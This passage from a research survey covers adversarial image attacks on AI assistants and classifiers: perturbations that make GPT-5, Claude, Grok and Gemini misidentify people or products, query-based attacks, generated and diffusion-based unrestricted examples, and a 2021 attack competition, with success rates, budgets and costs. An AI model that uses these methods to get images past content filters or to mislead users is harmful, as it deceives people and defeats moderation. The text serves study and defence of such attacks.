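Text in the image is the main obstacle to these attacks, because assistants read text well. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every assistant. They had to alter the whole screenshot, and even then, asking what the article said still produced the right name. Because the medicine boxes had labels, the researchers had to raise the perturbation budget to 32/255, which is far above the level at which people usually notice a change.

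A long answer can also expose the attack. When the researchers altered a picture of Tylenol, a common painkiller, to match Roaccutane, Grok warned that the drug would harm an unborn baby and mentioned Roaccutane by name. Asking Grok to answer in one sentence removed this clue. An attacker who writes the question can ask for a short answer, but one who only posts the picture depends on what other people ask.

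At 8/255, some changes are barely noticeable and others are easy to see in a high-resolution image. At 4/255, the assistants almost never named the celebrity the attacker had chosen. The Apple Watch attack did work at 4/255, probably because it only had to make the watch look less attractive, and many wrong impressions would do that.

The researchers call their success rates lower bounds because an attacker can try several images in private and post only one that works. They reported the problem to xAI, which runs Grok, in February 2026 and offered to wait two months before publishing, but received no reply.

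### Two versions of one portrait

In another test in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 two versions of one AI-generated portrait of a woman, the second altered to match a portrait of a man. A person sees the same woman in the same pose in both. Claude described two people who appeared to be of different genders and would not agree that they were the same person. Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT made the same mistake.

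When the researchers then asked which picture had been manipulated, all three assistants chose the right one and pointed to its visible noise. They could detect the tampering but did not correct their account of who was in the picture, so a user who asks only about the content may get no warning.

The attack apparently transfers so well because the noise contains a weak version of the target, which other models can also recognise. When the researchers optimised a random image to match the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking", the result contained a faint figure resembling Musk with a cigarette, along with pieces of the words. Grok's image generator turned this into a realistic picture of Musk smoking.

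Such features are coarse enough to survive some copying. The researchers say a screenshot of any altered picture in their paper is enough to mislead a reverse image search, though they give no success rates. They altered a photograph of Donald Trump to match Musk, and Google's search returned pages about Musk. An assistant that looks up a picture online to check its own answer may therefore get the same wrong answer from the search.

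### Finding the regions that affect the answer

An attacker can also use an assistant's answers to decide where to change the picture. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, cover small regions of the image with a grey patch and record how the model's description changes. They also ask the model whether the target is in the picture, and try to persuade it to describe the target. This takes 121 queries: three for each of 40 patches, and one to describe the uncovered image. The attack then changes mainly the regions that affected the answers most, and matches the target under eight encoders at once.

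The attacker can put these questions to the assistant under attack or to an open model. When the attacker questioned the assistant itself, the attack succeeded on 97% of 100 image pairs for GPT-5, 85% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and cost 15 to 21 cents per image. When the attacker questioned the open model Qwen3-VL instead, the rates were 93%, 81% and 64%, and the attacker sent nothing to the closed assistants before the final image.

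The questions made little difference for GPT-5 and Gemini, where two earlier attacks already succeeded 81% to 96% of the time. Against Claude, those attacks succeeded only 9% and 20% of the time, and the new attack without its map of important regions succeeded 19% of the time. With 100 images, the margin of error is up to about 10 points, so the small differences on GPT-5 and Gemini may be due to chance, but the improvement on Claude is far too large for that.

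All these figures are for a budget of 16/255. Smaller budgets changed the results a great deal.

| Perturbation budget | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

The ETH Zurich researchers fooled Claude Opus 4.6 several times at 8/255, the same budget at which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy had a 5% success rate against Claude. The ETH Zurich attack often needed only a short verdict, such as which watch to buy, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy needed a description that resembled the target. It also ran for 15,000 steps instead of 300, and its demonstrations used hand-picked pictures. A low success rate on one task is therefore weak evidence of how the same assistant will do on an easier one.

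The attack on GPT-5 succeeded 94% of the time, and still at least 90% of the time after the attacked images were resized or saved as JPEG files. Smoothing the images or adding random noise reduced its success to between 56% and 68%. Extended reasoning reduced success on Claude Sonnet 4.6 only from 64% to 60%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also uploaded 100 of their images through the assistants' ordinary websites and report 92% success. The same version of the attack averaged 79% in their main test, so the uploaded images may have been stronger than average.

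### What counts as a wrong description

Free text is even harder to score than the overlapping labels of the commercial services, because somebody has to read the assistant's sentence or paragraph and decide whether the attack worked. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a dog to match a picture of sewing tools. If the assistant describes a blanket, it has missed the dog but has not given the attacker's description. If it describes sewing tools with a dog in the background, it gets the main object wrong and mentions the target, but it also mentions the dog. A filter that blocks pictures of dogs based on these descriptions would block the photograph in the second case but not in the first.

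Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy use a standard based on the target. The assistant describes both the attacked image $x$ and the target image, and GPT-4o scores the similarity $s$ of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The attack succeeds if

$$s\big(\text{description}(x),\ \text{description}(x_{\text{target}})\big) \ge \tau,$$

with the threshold $\tau$ set at 0.3. They also checked how many of three keywords chosen for the target appeared in the description or followed from it. The table applies these standards to the same attack.

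| Standard for success | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of at least 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| Similarity of at least 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| Similarity of at least 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| Similarity of at least 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |
| At least one keyword | 91% | 80% | 78% |
| At least two keywords | 39% | 29% | 28% |
| All three keywords | 22% | 17% | 13% |

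The attack usually gets some of the target into the description, but seldom most of it. The choice of standard can change which attack looks best. On GPT-5, an earlier method called M-Attack has almost the same success rate as the new one at the 0.3 threshold, but it gets at least two keywords into 63% of descriptions, compared with 39% for the new method.

The loose threshold has some support. Three people judged 300 descriptions without seeing the scores, and their majority vote agreed with GPT-4o's verdict in 94% of cases. The weakest attacks succeeded only 0% to 4% of the time, so GPT-4o evidently gives unrelated descriptions low scores. But the people also judged only whether a description matched the target's meaning. Their agreement supports 0.3 as a test of rough resemblance, which may be enough to mislead a shopper but not to put a particular false claim in the assistant's answer.

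An attack's measured success rate depends on the question put to the assistant as well as on the judge. In *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026) built untargeted attacks on a single ResNet-50 classifier with a budget of 16/255, and tested 100 images on three assistants using two questions. They first asked whether the image was a photo of its true class, yes or no, and counted "no" as a success. They then asked what the main object was, and Claude 3.5 judged whether the answer named the true class or a synonym.

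| Assistant | Success with the yes-or-no question | Success with the open question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 89% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 | 59% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 67% |

On the same images, Qwen2-VL looks much weaker than Claude 3.5 with one question and equally weak with the other. A yes-or-no question names the right object, which may help some assistants recognise it when it is damaged. With an open question, ordinary mistakes can count as successes for the attacker, such as when the assistant names a different object in the photograph or gives only the general kind of animal. Liang and colleagues don't report how often the assistants failed on the unaltered photographs, so the share of failures that the attack caused is unknown.

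### Whether newer models are harder to fool

The best evidence on models from the second half of 2026 comes from *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026). It tests targeted attacks on three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 1,000 image pairs for each. The strongest earlier attack succeeded 45% of the time on average, and no earlier attack succeeded more than 25% of the time on GPT-5.6 Luna. These earlier attacks included an improved version of M-Attack, which had reached 96% on GPT-5 in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's test. The two studies used different pictures and may have judged success differently, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but newer GPT models appear to resist these older attacks better.

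The paper's own attack partly reversed the drop in success, averaging 67% over the five models. It raised success on Luna from 25% to 56% and on the other two GPT-5.6 versions by about 29 points, but by only 7 points on Claude Opus 5 and 10 on Gemini 3.7 Flash. At least some of the GPT models' resistance was therefore specific to the earlier attacks.

Newer models are not always harder to fool. On one set of 50 attacked images, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's method succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-4o and 94% on GPT-5. M-Attack succeeded on 81% of images for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 49% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the older model was using its reasoning mode and the newer one may not have been. Differences between companies were often larger, with M-Attack succeeding on only 9% of images for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

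Assistants, like the labelling services, change over time. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), which tests both misdescription and failures of image moderation, notes that an assistant's answers can also depend on the tester's settings. A lower attack success rate on a newer version could therefore come from a change in how the service prepares images rather than from a better encoder.

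## Adversarial images that are generated, recoloured or simply found

Most of the attacks described so far start from a chosen picture or object and add noise or a pattern. An attacker who can submit any picture with the right content can also generate a new one, recolour a photograph, or search ordinary photographs for one the classifier gets wrong. Somebody then has to decide what each new picture shows.

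### Searching a generator for a misread picture

Song and colleagues, who defined unrestricted adversarial examples, also built an attack that finds them using a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks are trained against each other. The generator $g$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ and a class label $y$ into an image, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. The version they used also trains an auxiliary classifier $c$ to predict the class of each image, which encourages the generator to produce images that match $y$. After training, the label "3" with different values of $z$ gives different handwritten 3s.

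The attacker fixes the label at $y_{\text{source}}$, the class people should see, and searches for a $z$ that makes the target classifier $f$ answer $y_{\text{target}}$. The search minimises

$$-\log f\big(y_{\text{target}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}})\big) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m} \sum_{j} \max(0,\, d_j - \epsilon) - \lambda_2 \log c\big(y_{\text{source}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}})\big).$$

The first term is small when the target classifier gives the wrong class a high probability. In the second, $d_j$ is the distance that the $j$th of the $m$ numbers in $z$ has moved from its random starting value, so the term penalises any number that moves more than $\epsilon$. Without this penalty, the search might return the same picture from every starting point. The third term is small when the auxiliary classifier still recognises the source class. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance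 between the three terms.

The third term is only a partial safeguard, because the auxiliary classifier is a neural network that the search can fool too. Song and colleagues hoped that its mistakes would differ from the target's, and relied on their five paid workers to check the images. Workers could click "N/A" if an image did not look like any class. On ordinary handwritten digits, the workers' majority vote matched the known label 99.6% of the time.

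Song and colleagues first attacked two certified defences, which come with a proof that no change within a budget can alter the label of a given image. According to the proofs, no attack with a budget of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale could succeed more than 35.0% of the time against one network and 5.8% against the other. Song and colleagues generated 10,000 digits that each network misclassified, and the workers saw the intended digit in 86.6% and 88.8% of them. This doesn't contradict the proofs, which only cover images close to the ones in the dataset. The attack did worst on the digit 1, where the workers agreed with the intended label only 48% and 57% of the time.

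Adversarial training did not stop the attack either.

| Adversarially trained classifier | Success of a small-budget attack | Success of generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| House numbers | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Gender from faces | 20.5% | 91.1% |

Any wrong label counted as a success for the small-budget attacks, but the generated images had to produce a chosen label, so the comparison, if anything, understates the difference.

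The attacker needs the classifier's weights, and the images transferred poorly to other classifiers. An ordinary ResNet correctly labelled 93% of the digits made to fool one adversarially trained network, and the two certified networks correctly labelled 77% and 84%. When Song and colleagues also let the attack add noise of up to 0.3 to each pixel value, accuracy on the digits fell to 74% for the ordinary ResNet and 63% for the certified network with the stronger guarantee. Workers shown a generated digit beside a real one picked out the fake about 77% of the time, though that would matter little to someone evading a content filter.

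### Changing colour and texture

A simpler way to make a large change is to alter the colours in a photograph and keep the shapes. Song and colleagues mention an earlier attack that shifts each pixel's hue and saturation but not its brightness. People can usually still recognise the object, but skin may turn green. ColorFool, an attack from 2020, avoids this by dividing the photograph into regions. It keeps people, sky, plants and water within natural-looking colours and lets everything else, such as a car or a wall, take on almost any colour. It tries random recolourings until the label changes, so it needs only the model's outputs.

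Anand Bhattad and colleagues published two gradient-based attacks in the same year. One passes a grey version of the photograph through a colourisation network and adjusts the colour hints given to that network until the target misclassifies the result. The other transfers texture from a different picture.

Such changes far exceed any small perturbation budget. Repainting a pure red car pure blue moves two of the three values at each of its pixels by the full 255. Classifiers are vulnerable to this because they rely heavily on colour and texture. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) observed this reliance in *Natural Adversarial Examples* after looking through tens of thousands of misclassified photographs. In one of their examples, a classifier confidently but wrongly labels a photograph "banana", then classifies it correctly once the colours have changed.

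Larger changes also make people more likely to misread the picture. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes attacks that use a generator with separate controls for overall style and fine random detail. Three workers labelled each of 4,800 images, mostly of rooms and other scenes. The majority chose the intended class for 99.7% of the images with altered detail and 98.7% of those with altered style, a few of which had become unrecognisable.

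### Steering a diffusion model

Later attacks mostly replaced GANs with diffusion models because these produce better images, as *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) explains. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to a picture. It creates an image by starting from noise and removing it over many steps.

An attacker can interfere at each step. *ScoreAdv* (2025) describes an attack in which the diffusion model first produces its next, slightly cleaner image $\bar{x}_{t-1}$. The attack then uses the target classifier's gradient to push that image towards the wrong label. In its simplest form, the update is

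$$x_{t-1} = \bar{x}_{t-1} + s \, \nabla \log f(y_{\text{target}} \mid \bar{x}_{t-1}),$$

where $s$ sets the strength of the push. The remaining steps treat the result as one more noisy picture to clean up, which tends to turn the push into plausible shapes and textures instead of visible static. Another method adds ordinary small-budget noise to a finished photograph and then has a diffusion model redraw it.

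Choosing $s$ is difficult. With a weak push, the classifier still gives the right label, but a strong push can change what the picture shows. Designers of image generators use nearly the same gradient step to make a diffusion model draw a requested class, so an attack meant to produce a dog that the classifier calls a cat can end up drawing a cat. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) treats fooling the classifier and preserving the picture as conflicting goals, and separates them into two stages to make the generation more stable.

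*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* deals with the same problem in an attack that retrains the generator itself. Such a generator could make the classifier output the target class by simply drawing that class instead of the requested one. The paper therefore counts an attack as successful only if people still see the requested class in the image. Many other researchers have been less careful. *How Real Is Real?* (2024), a survey of unrestricted attacks on images, calls for more human evaluation and offers standard questions and software for it.

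### What a generator-based attack costs in queries

The attacks on GANs and diffusion models described above use the target's gradient, which a commercial service does not reveal. Early attempts to do without it needed many queries. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites one method that took hundreds of thousands and another that took up to 20,000 but needed a generator trained on the right kind of picture, such as faces.

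Their own attack, from May 2026, uses only the top label. It relies on an autoencoder, in which an encoder $E$ compresses a photograph $x_0$ into a shorter list of numbers $z_0 = E(x_0)$ and a decoder $G$ rebuilds the picture from the list. The rebuilt picture is blurry, so the attack never submits it. It changes the list to some other $z$ and adds only the difference between the two rebuilt pictures to the original photograph:

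$$x_{\text{adv}} = x_0 + G(z) - G(z_0).$$

The attack starts from a $z$ that gives a wrong label. It tries random variations to estimate which direction leads further into the wrong class, then moves $z$ along an arc back towards $z_0$ as long as the label stays wrong. Each round makes the change smaller. The table shows the average size of the change against a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, converted from the L2 norm into the change per pixel value if every value moved equally.

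| Queries | Any wrong label | A chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.8 in 255 | 43 in 255 |
| 2,500 | 2.5 in 255 | 28 in 255 |
| 5,000 | 1.9 in 255 | 16 in 255 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 in 255 | 8.4 in 255 |

At the 2018 price for Clarifai's nudity detector, 10,000 queries would cost about $24. The paper's claimed sixfold reduction in the size of targeted changes is relative to a 2023 method that did badly on this task. HopSkipJump, an older pixel-based method, got the changes down to about 14 in 255 with 10,000 queries, so the improvement over the best rival was closer to a factor of 1.7.

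Khine and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained vision transformer. After 10,000 queries, the average change needed to produce a chosen label was 11 in 255, compared with 4 for an ordinary transformer. The change needed to produce any wrong label was almost the same for both models, about 2 in 255. Although the attack uses a decoder, it keeps the picture close to an original, so the original label should usually still apply. The attack is therefore less useful for showing what an attacker could do with an entirely new picture.

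### Photographs that fail without any change

The cheapest method needs no generator and no gradients. The attacker submits ordinary photographs until the classifier gets one wrong, which is the test set attack that Gilmer and colleagues described. If the classifier misreads a share $e$ of suitable photographs, the chance that at least one of $k$ random ones gets through is

$$1 - (1 - e)^k.$$

With an error rate of 10%, an attacker needs 22 photographs for a 90% chance that at least one succeeds. With an error rate of 1%, the attacker needs 230, which is still few for a program that posts automatically. A harasser who needs a picture of one particular person may not have that many.

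Hendrycks and colleagues used this method on a large scale to build ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs that nobody had altered to fool a classifier. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, leaving out pairs that are easy to confuse so that any mistake would be glaring. They then downloaded photographs from iNaturalist (a site for wildlife observations), Flickr and a search engine, and ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each. They discarded a photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. To keep the mistakes varied, they allowed each mix-up, such as Persian cat for lynx, at most 15 times, then picked clear pictures by hand.

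The researchers started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. Even under this strict standard, the networks failed on 8,925 of them, or 11%. Limiting how often the same mix-up could appear left 1,452. The researchers selected 80 of these, though they say they could have chosen hundreds more.

Many of the mistakes came from the background. The networks associated snow with shovels, wood with nails, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. They labelled a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel, depending on the picture. An attacker who knows these patterns can choose photographs that are likely to be misclassified, and will need fewer tries than the formula gives.

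The photographs also fooled models that had not been used to select them. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch scored 2.2% on ImageNet-A, whereas ordinary classifiers correctly label at least 90% of normal ImageNet photographs from the same 200 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%. Training on ten times as much data raised the ResNet-50's score to 11%, and the best vision transformer they tried reached 28%. An adversarially trained network scored 1.7%. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with newer models, in that versions of CLIP hardened against adversarial changes can be more vulnerable to natural cases.

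### How newer models score on ImageNet-A

Scores have risen greatly since 2019. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested models that match pictures with class names and were not specifically trained on ImageNet's labels.

| Model | Size of image encoder (parameters) | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, base | 0.1 billion | 76.2% | 45.1% |
| Perception Encoder, base | 0.1 billion | 78.4% | 62.4% |
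| Perception Encoder, large | 0.3 billion | 83.5% | 89.0% |
| SigLIP 2, giant | 1.1 billion | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Perception Encoder, giant | 1.9 billion | 85.4% | 92.6% |

*DINOv3* (2025), which describes a large model that learns mainly from unlabelled images, reports a score just below Perception Encoder's. The best models now do better on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, probably because ImageNet-A's 200 classes are easier to tell apart. The small models do much worse, which matters to an operator who screens millions of uploads and wants to keep computing costs down.

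The giant model may still have many natural adversarial examples of its own despite scoring 92.6%, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose the photographs to defeat a ResNet-50. Anyone could run the same filter with Perception Encoder instead and keep only the photographs it misclassifies. Finding them would take more downloads, and how many more depends on the model's error rate on the pictures an attacker wants to post.

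The remaining 7.4% may also contain few real mistakes, because some of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that at least 433 of the 7,500 photographs (5.8%) have the wrong label. Guo (2026) reports in *Hard or Mislabeled?* that one annotator, who labelled a sample without seeing the official labels, put the share at 10%, with an uncertainty range of 5% to 16%. If those estimates are right, a model that never made a mistake would score about 90% to 94%.

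### How bad labels inflate a success rate

Wrong labels are a particular problem for this kind of attack because the attacker searches for pictures where the classifier disagrees with the label. A correct answer disagrees with a wrong label, and it may also disagree with the label of a picture that shows several things. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) gives the example of a photograph labelled "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence, where a model that answers "barn" gets no credit.

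Suppose an attacker downloads 1,000 photographs with user-supplied tags. Of these, 920 are clear and correctly tagged, 40 have the wrong tag, and 40 show several objects but have only one tag. The classifier mislabels 5% of the clear photographs. Its label also differs from the tag for most of the wrongly tagged photographs, and for half of those with several objects, because it labels an object other than the tagged one. To find stronger examples, the attacker then keeps only the photographs for which a second classifier's label also differs from the tag.

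| Kind of photograph | Number | Counted as errors by one classifier | Counted as errors by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, right tag | 920 | 46 | 15 |
| Wrong tag | 40 | 36 | 33 |
| Several objects | 40 | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 102 | 60 |

The measured success rate is 10.2%, about twice the true rate of 5% on clear photographs. The second classifier worsens this error by removing most of the genuine mistakes, which differ from model to model, while keeping most of the bad labels. Three quarters of the final "adversarial examples" are therefore labelling errors.

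Guo measured the same effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, using 66 classifiers and the new labels made by Volkov and colleagues. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the 1,892 photographs that all 66 classifiers got "wrong", the share was 61%. If $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, $f$ the share of all photographs that survive the filter, and $c$ the share of the mislabelled ones that survive, then the share of wrong labels among the survivors is

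$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}.$$

With $\pi = 0.111$, $f = 0.038$ and $\theta = 0.61$, $c$ is about 21%. About 1.7% of the correctly labelled photographs survived, so a wrong label made survival roughly 12 times as likely. Another 26% of the survivors had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single kind of object that no model could name, which is what someone collecting natural adversarial examples would want.

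Checking images by hand helps remove those with wrong labels. When Guo ran ImageNet-A's filter on ImageNet's own photographs without the manual selection, 24% of the photographs that passed had wrong labels, compared with an estimated 10% in ImageNet-A. The two sets of photographs come from different sources, so the manual selection may not explain the whole gap.

Even without a filter, bad labels can make a model look considerably weaker than it is. Volkov and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's error rate on ImageNet fell from 27.5% with the original labels to 22.4% with corrected ones, so nearly a fifth of its apparent errors came from the labels. The correction made almost no difference for EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's labels.

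Human votes on new images reduce these errors, but how much depends on how many voters must agree. Suppose each of five workers reads a clear picture correctly 90% of the time. A majority will be right for 99% of clear pictures, but all five will be right for only 59%. If a picture is so ambiguous that each worker has an even chance of choosing the intended class, it will pass a majority vote half the time and a unanimous vote only 3% of the time. A unanimity rule, such as the one Brown and colleagues chose for their contest, therefore removes nearly all the ambiguous pictures but also many clear ones. All five workers agreed on a label for only about half of Song and colleagues' images, depending on the dataset, so their success rates of 84% and above would have been far lower if they had required a unanimous vote.

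## The 2021 ImageNet competition for unrestricted attacks

Early in 2021, Tsinghua University and Alibaba, which sells an image classification service, held a public competition for attacks on ImageNet classifiers, with no perturbation budget. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) explain in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* that the organisers considered large, visible changes the greater threat, as long as people can still tell what the picture shows, because real attackers don't have to keep their changes small. The organisers hoped that testing many such attacks would show where current models are weak and help to build "a more robust image classification service".

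Alibaba Security's contest page, *CVPR-2021 AIC Phase VI Track2* (2021), lists 1,559 teams and a first prize of $20,000. But the organisers received 3,007 submissions from only around a hundred teams, so most registered teams apparently never submitted anything.

### Three stages against hidden models

The organisers took 15 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and used a third of the 15,000 in each stage. They kept only photographs that the target models classified correctly, so an unaltered photograph could not count as a successful attack.

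Entrants altered the photographs on their own computers and uploaded the results, without access to the target models. The first-stage targets were EfficientNet-B5, ResNeXt-101 and Inception-v4. For the second stage, which lasted seven days, the organisers switched to three larger networks: EfficientNet-L2, ResNeSt-269 and a large vision transformer. In both stages, the organisers padded and blurred each image before classifying it, as a mild defence.

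Teams could submit five times a day and see their scores on a leaderboard that the organisers updated every hour. A single score for 5,000 images is far less informative than a commercial service's responses to a query attack, but it is enough to compare two methods or tune a setting.

The top ten teams from the second stage reached the final, along with ten that experts picked from lower-ranked teams. (Chen and colleagues give the range as 11th to 30th in one place and 11th to 50th in another.) The finalists submitted their software, and the organisers ran it on the last 5,000 photographs, which no entrant had seen. Chen and colleagues don't name the target models for the final.

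### The machine score

A computer scored the first two stages by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1:

$$S = 100 \times S_{\text{ASR}} \times S_{\text{FID}} \times S_{\text{LPIPS}}.$$

$S_{\text{ASR}}$ is the attack success rate, the share of images that the target mislabelled. Any wrong label counted as a success, a practice that *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) criticises in transfer experiments because many ImageNet classes are very similar.

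The second number measures how natural the images look as a group, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which researchers developed to judge image generators. An Inception network converts every image in a set into a list of features. The calculation then summarises the originals by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of their features, does the same for the attacked images, and compares the two:

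$$\text{FID} = \|\mu - \hat{\mu}\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma + \hat{\Sigma} - 2(\Sigma \hat{\Sigma})^{1/2}\big).$$

Two identical sets have an FID of 0. The organisers converted the distance into a score with

$$S_{\text{FID}} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\min(\text{FID}, 200)}{200}}.$$

FID doesn't compare an attacked image with its own original. An entrant could have replaced all 5,000 photographs with others from the internet that classifiers are known to get wrong, and still had a low FID, because the replacements would also be real photographs. Chen and colleagues say they added the third number mainly to prevent this substitution, which they call "meaningless in this competition".

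That number comes from learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), a distance between two images that is meant to track human judgement. It passes both images through a network called VGG, measures how far apart their features are at each position, and averages over positions and adds up the layers. Here the two images are always an original and its altered version. The organisers treated any LPIPS below 0.2 as 0.2 and any above 0.7 as 0.7, then computed

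$$S_{\text{LPIPS}} = \sqrt{1 - 2(\text{LPIPS} - 0.2)}.$$

An entry with a success rate of 0.8, an FID of 40 and an LPIPS of 0.3 therefore scores $100 \times 0.8 \times 0.894 \times 0.894 = 64$. Reducing its LPIPS to 0.2 would raise the score to about 72, about the same gain as raising the success rate from 80% to 89%. An attack that always fooled the target, with the same FID but an LPIPS of 0.5, would score only 57. At an LPIPS of 0.7 the score is zero, even if the pictures look natural and clearly show the right object.

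An ordinary small-budget attack scores extremely well on this scale if the attacker has the model's weights. Xiang, Liu and Zheng (2021), in *Improving Visual Quality of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Wavelet-VAE*, ran projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255 against five networks and measured success, FID and LPIPS on similar scales. Multiplying their figures gives scores of 94 to 99. An attack designed to transfer, with the same budget, would have scored 71 to 77, mostly because its images did worse on both FID and LPIPS. The hard part of the contest was therefore fooling a hidden model without changing the image too conspicuously, and entrants had little reason to abandon small changes.

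### Human judges in the final

In the final, five people compared each successful image with its original. They first voted on whether the meaning had changed, and an image scored nothing if the majority thought so. They also rated its quality on five levels, from practically the same as the original down to barely recognisable. Chen and colleagues number the best level 1, but their formula rewards higher numbers, so 5 must have been the best in practice. The final score adds up the results over the images that fooled the target:

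$$S_{\text{final}} = \sum_{\hat{x}\ \text{misclassified}} S_s(\hat{x}) \times \frac{S_q(\hat{x})}{5},$$

where $S_s$ is 1 if the meaning is unchanged and 0 otherwise, and $S_q$ is the average quality rating. A perfect entry would have scored 5,000. The five best did much worse than that.

| Team | Stage 1 success | Stage 1 score | Stage 2 success | Stage 2 score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
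| AdvRandom | 86.96% | 81.98 | 82.76% | 74.93 | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 46.08% | 42.40 | 76.04% | 57.32 | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 92.78% | 84.69 | 76.6% | 63.31 | 1,861 |
| Advers | 95.14% | 87.80 | 80.0% | 66.27 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 78.26% | 71.17 | 80.0% | 56.37 | 1,805 |

Advers led these five in the first stage but came fourth in the final, while GoodAdv rose from last of the five to second. Chen and colleagues write that GoodAdv had the lowest success rate and score in both early stages, and that it came second because most of its images had good visual quality. They are slightly wrong about the early stages, since fangzheng00 had a lower score in stage 2, and their explanation for GoodAdv's second place is doubtful.

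### What put the runner-up second

The final score can be split into a success rate and an average quality. If the target misclassifies a share $s$ of the 5,000 images, and those images have an average quality of $Q$ (counting any with a changed meaning as zero), then

$$S_{\text{final}} = 5{,}000 \times s \times \frac{Q}{5} = 1{,}000 \, s \, Q.$$

The winners report an average quality of 2.85 out of 5, which implies that they fooled the target with about 78% of their images. The fifth-placed team, fangzheng00, reports a success rate of 78.38%, so its average quality was $1{,}805 / 783.8 = 2.30$. The winners also give 2.3 as the next best quality after their own, so fangzheng00, not GoodAdv, apparently had the second-best images.

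The winners' paper, *Towards Transferable Adversarial Perturbations with Minimum Norm* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2021), also charts the average quality of the top six entries. The next value below 2.30 is 2.26. If GoodAdv's quality was no higher than that, it needed a success rate of at least 93% to reach 2,114 points. This is an inference from rounded figures, but it suggests that GoodAdv came second mainly because it fooled the target very often.

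Image quality did help GoodAdv against Advers. Advers reports a success rate of 95.48% in the final, which gives an average quality of 1.90, and GoodAdv's must have been at least 2.11 because no success rate can exceed 100%. But GoodAdv's images also did not stand out on the automated measures. Dividing each stage 2 score by the success rate leaves the combined mark for FID and LPIPS, which was 0.91 for AdvRandom, 0.83 for Advers and DemiguiseWoo, 0.75 for GoodAdv and 0.70 for fangzheng00.

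By the same calculation, the winning entry had the lowest success rate of the five finalists. Someone trying to get banned pictures past a filter cares about that rate and about whether customers can recognise the picture, and might have preferred the second- or fourth-placed attack. The judges' ratings also show that few of the images were subtle. The middle of the five levels was "so so", and at the level below it people couldn't recognise the object at a glance. Four of the top five entries averaged closer to that lower level than to "so so", although images with a changed meaning pull these averages down.

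### The winning attack

AdvRandom's three members, from Peking University and the University of Waterloo, began by observing that some photographs are much easier to get misclassified than others. A single perturbation budget for all of them is too small for the difficult ones and distorts the easy ones more than necessary. Ideally, an attacker would make the smallest change that fools the target model, but an attacker who cannot see the model can't tell when the change is large enough.

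The team borrowed a solution from ordinary machine learning, where researchers test a model on examples they kept out of its training. They built the attack on an ensemble of eight surrogate models, and used a second ensemble of eight only to check whether the image would fool a model that the attack had not been built on.

For each photograph, the attack tries budgets of 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 32 and 64 out of 255, in that order. At each budget it changes the image to raise the loss of the first ensemble, then uses the second ensemble to compute the probability of the true class. It stops once this probability is below 1%. Checking against the first ensemble would stop the search too early, because the attack is designed to fool those networks.

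Within each budget, the attack combines three known ways of helping an image to transfer:

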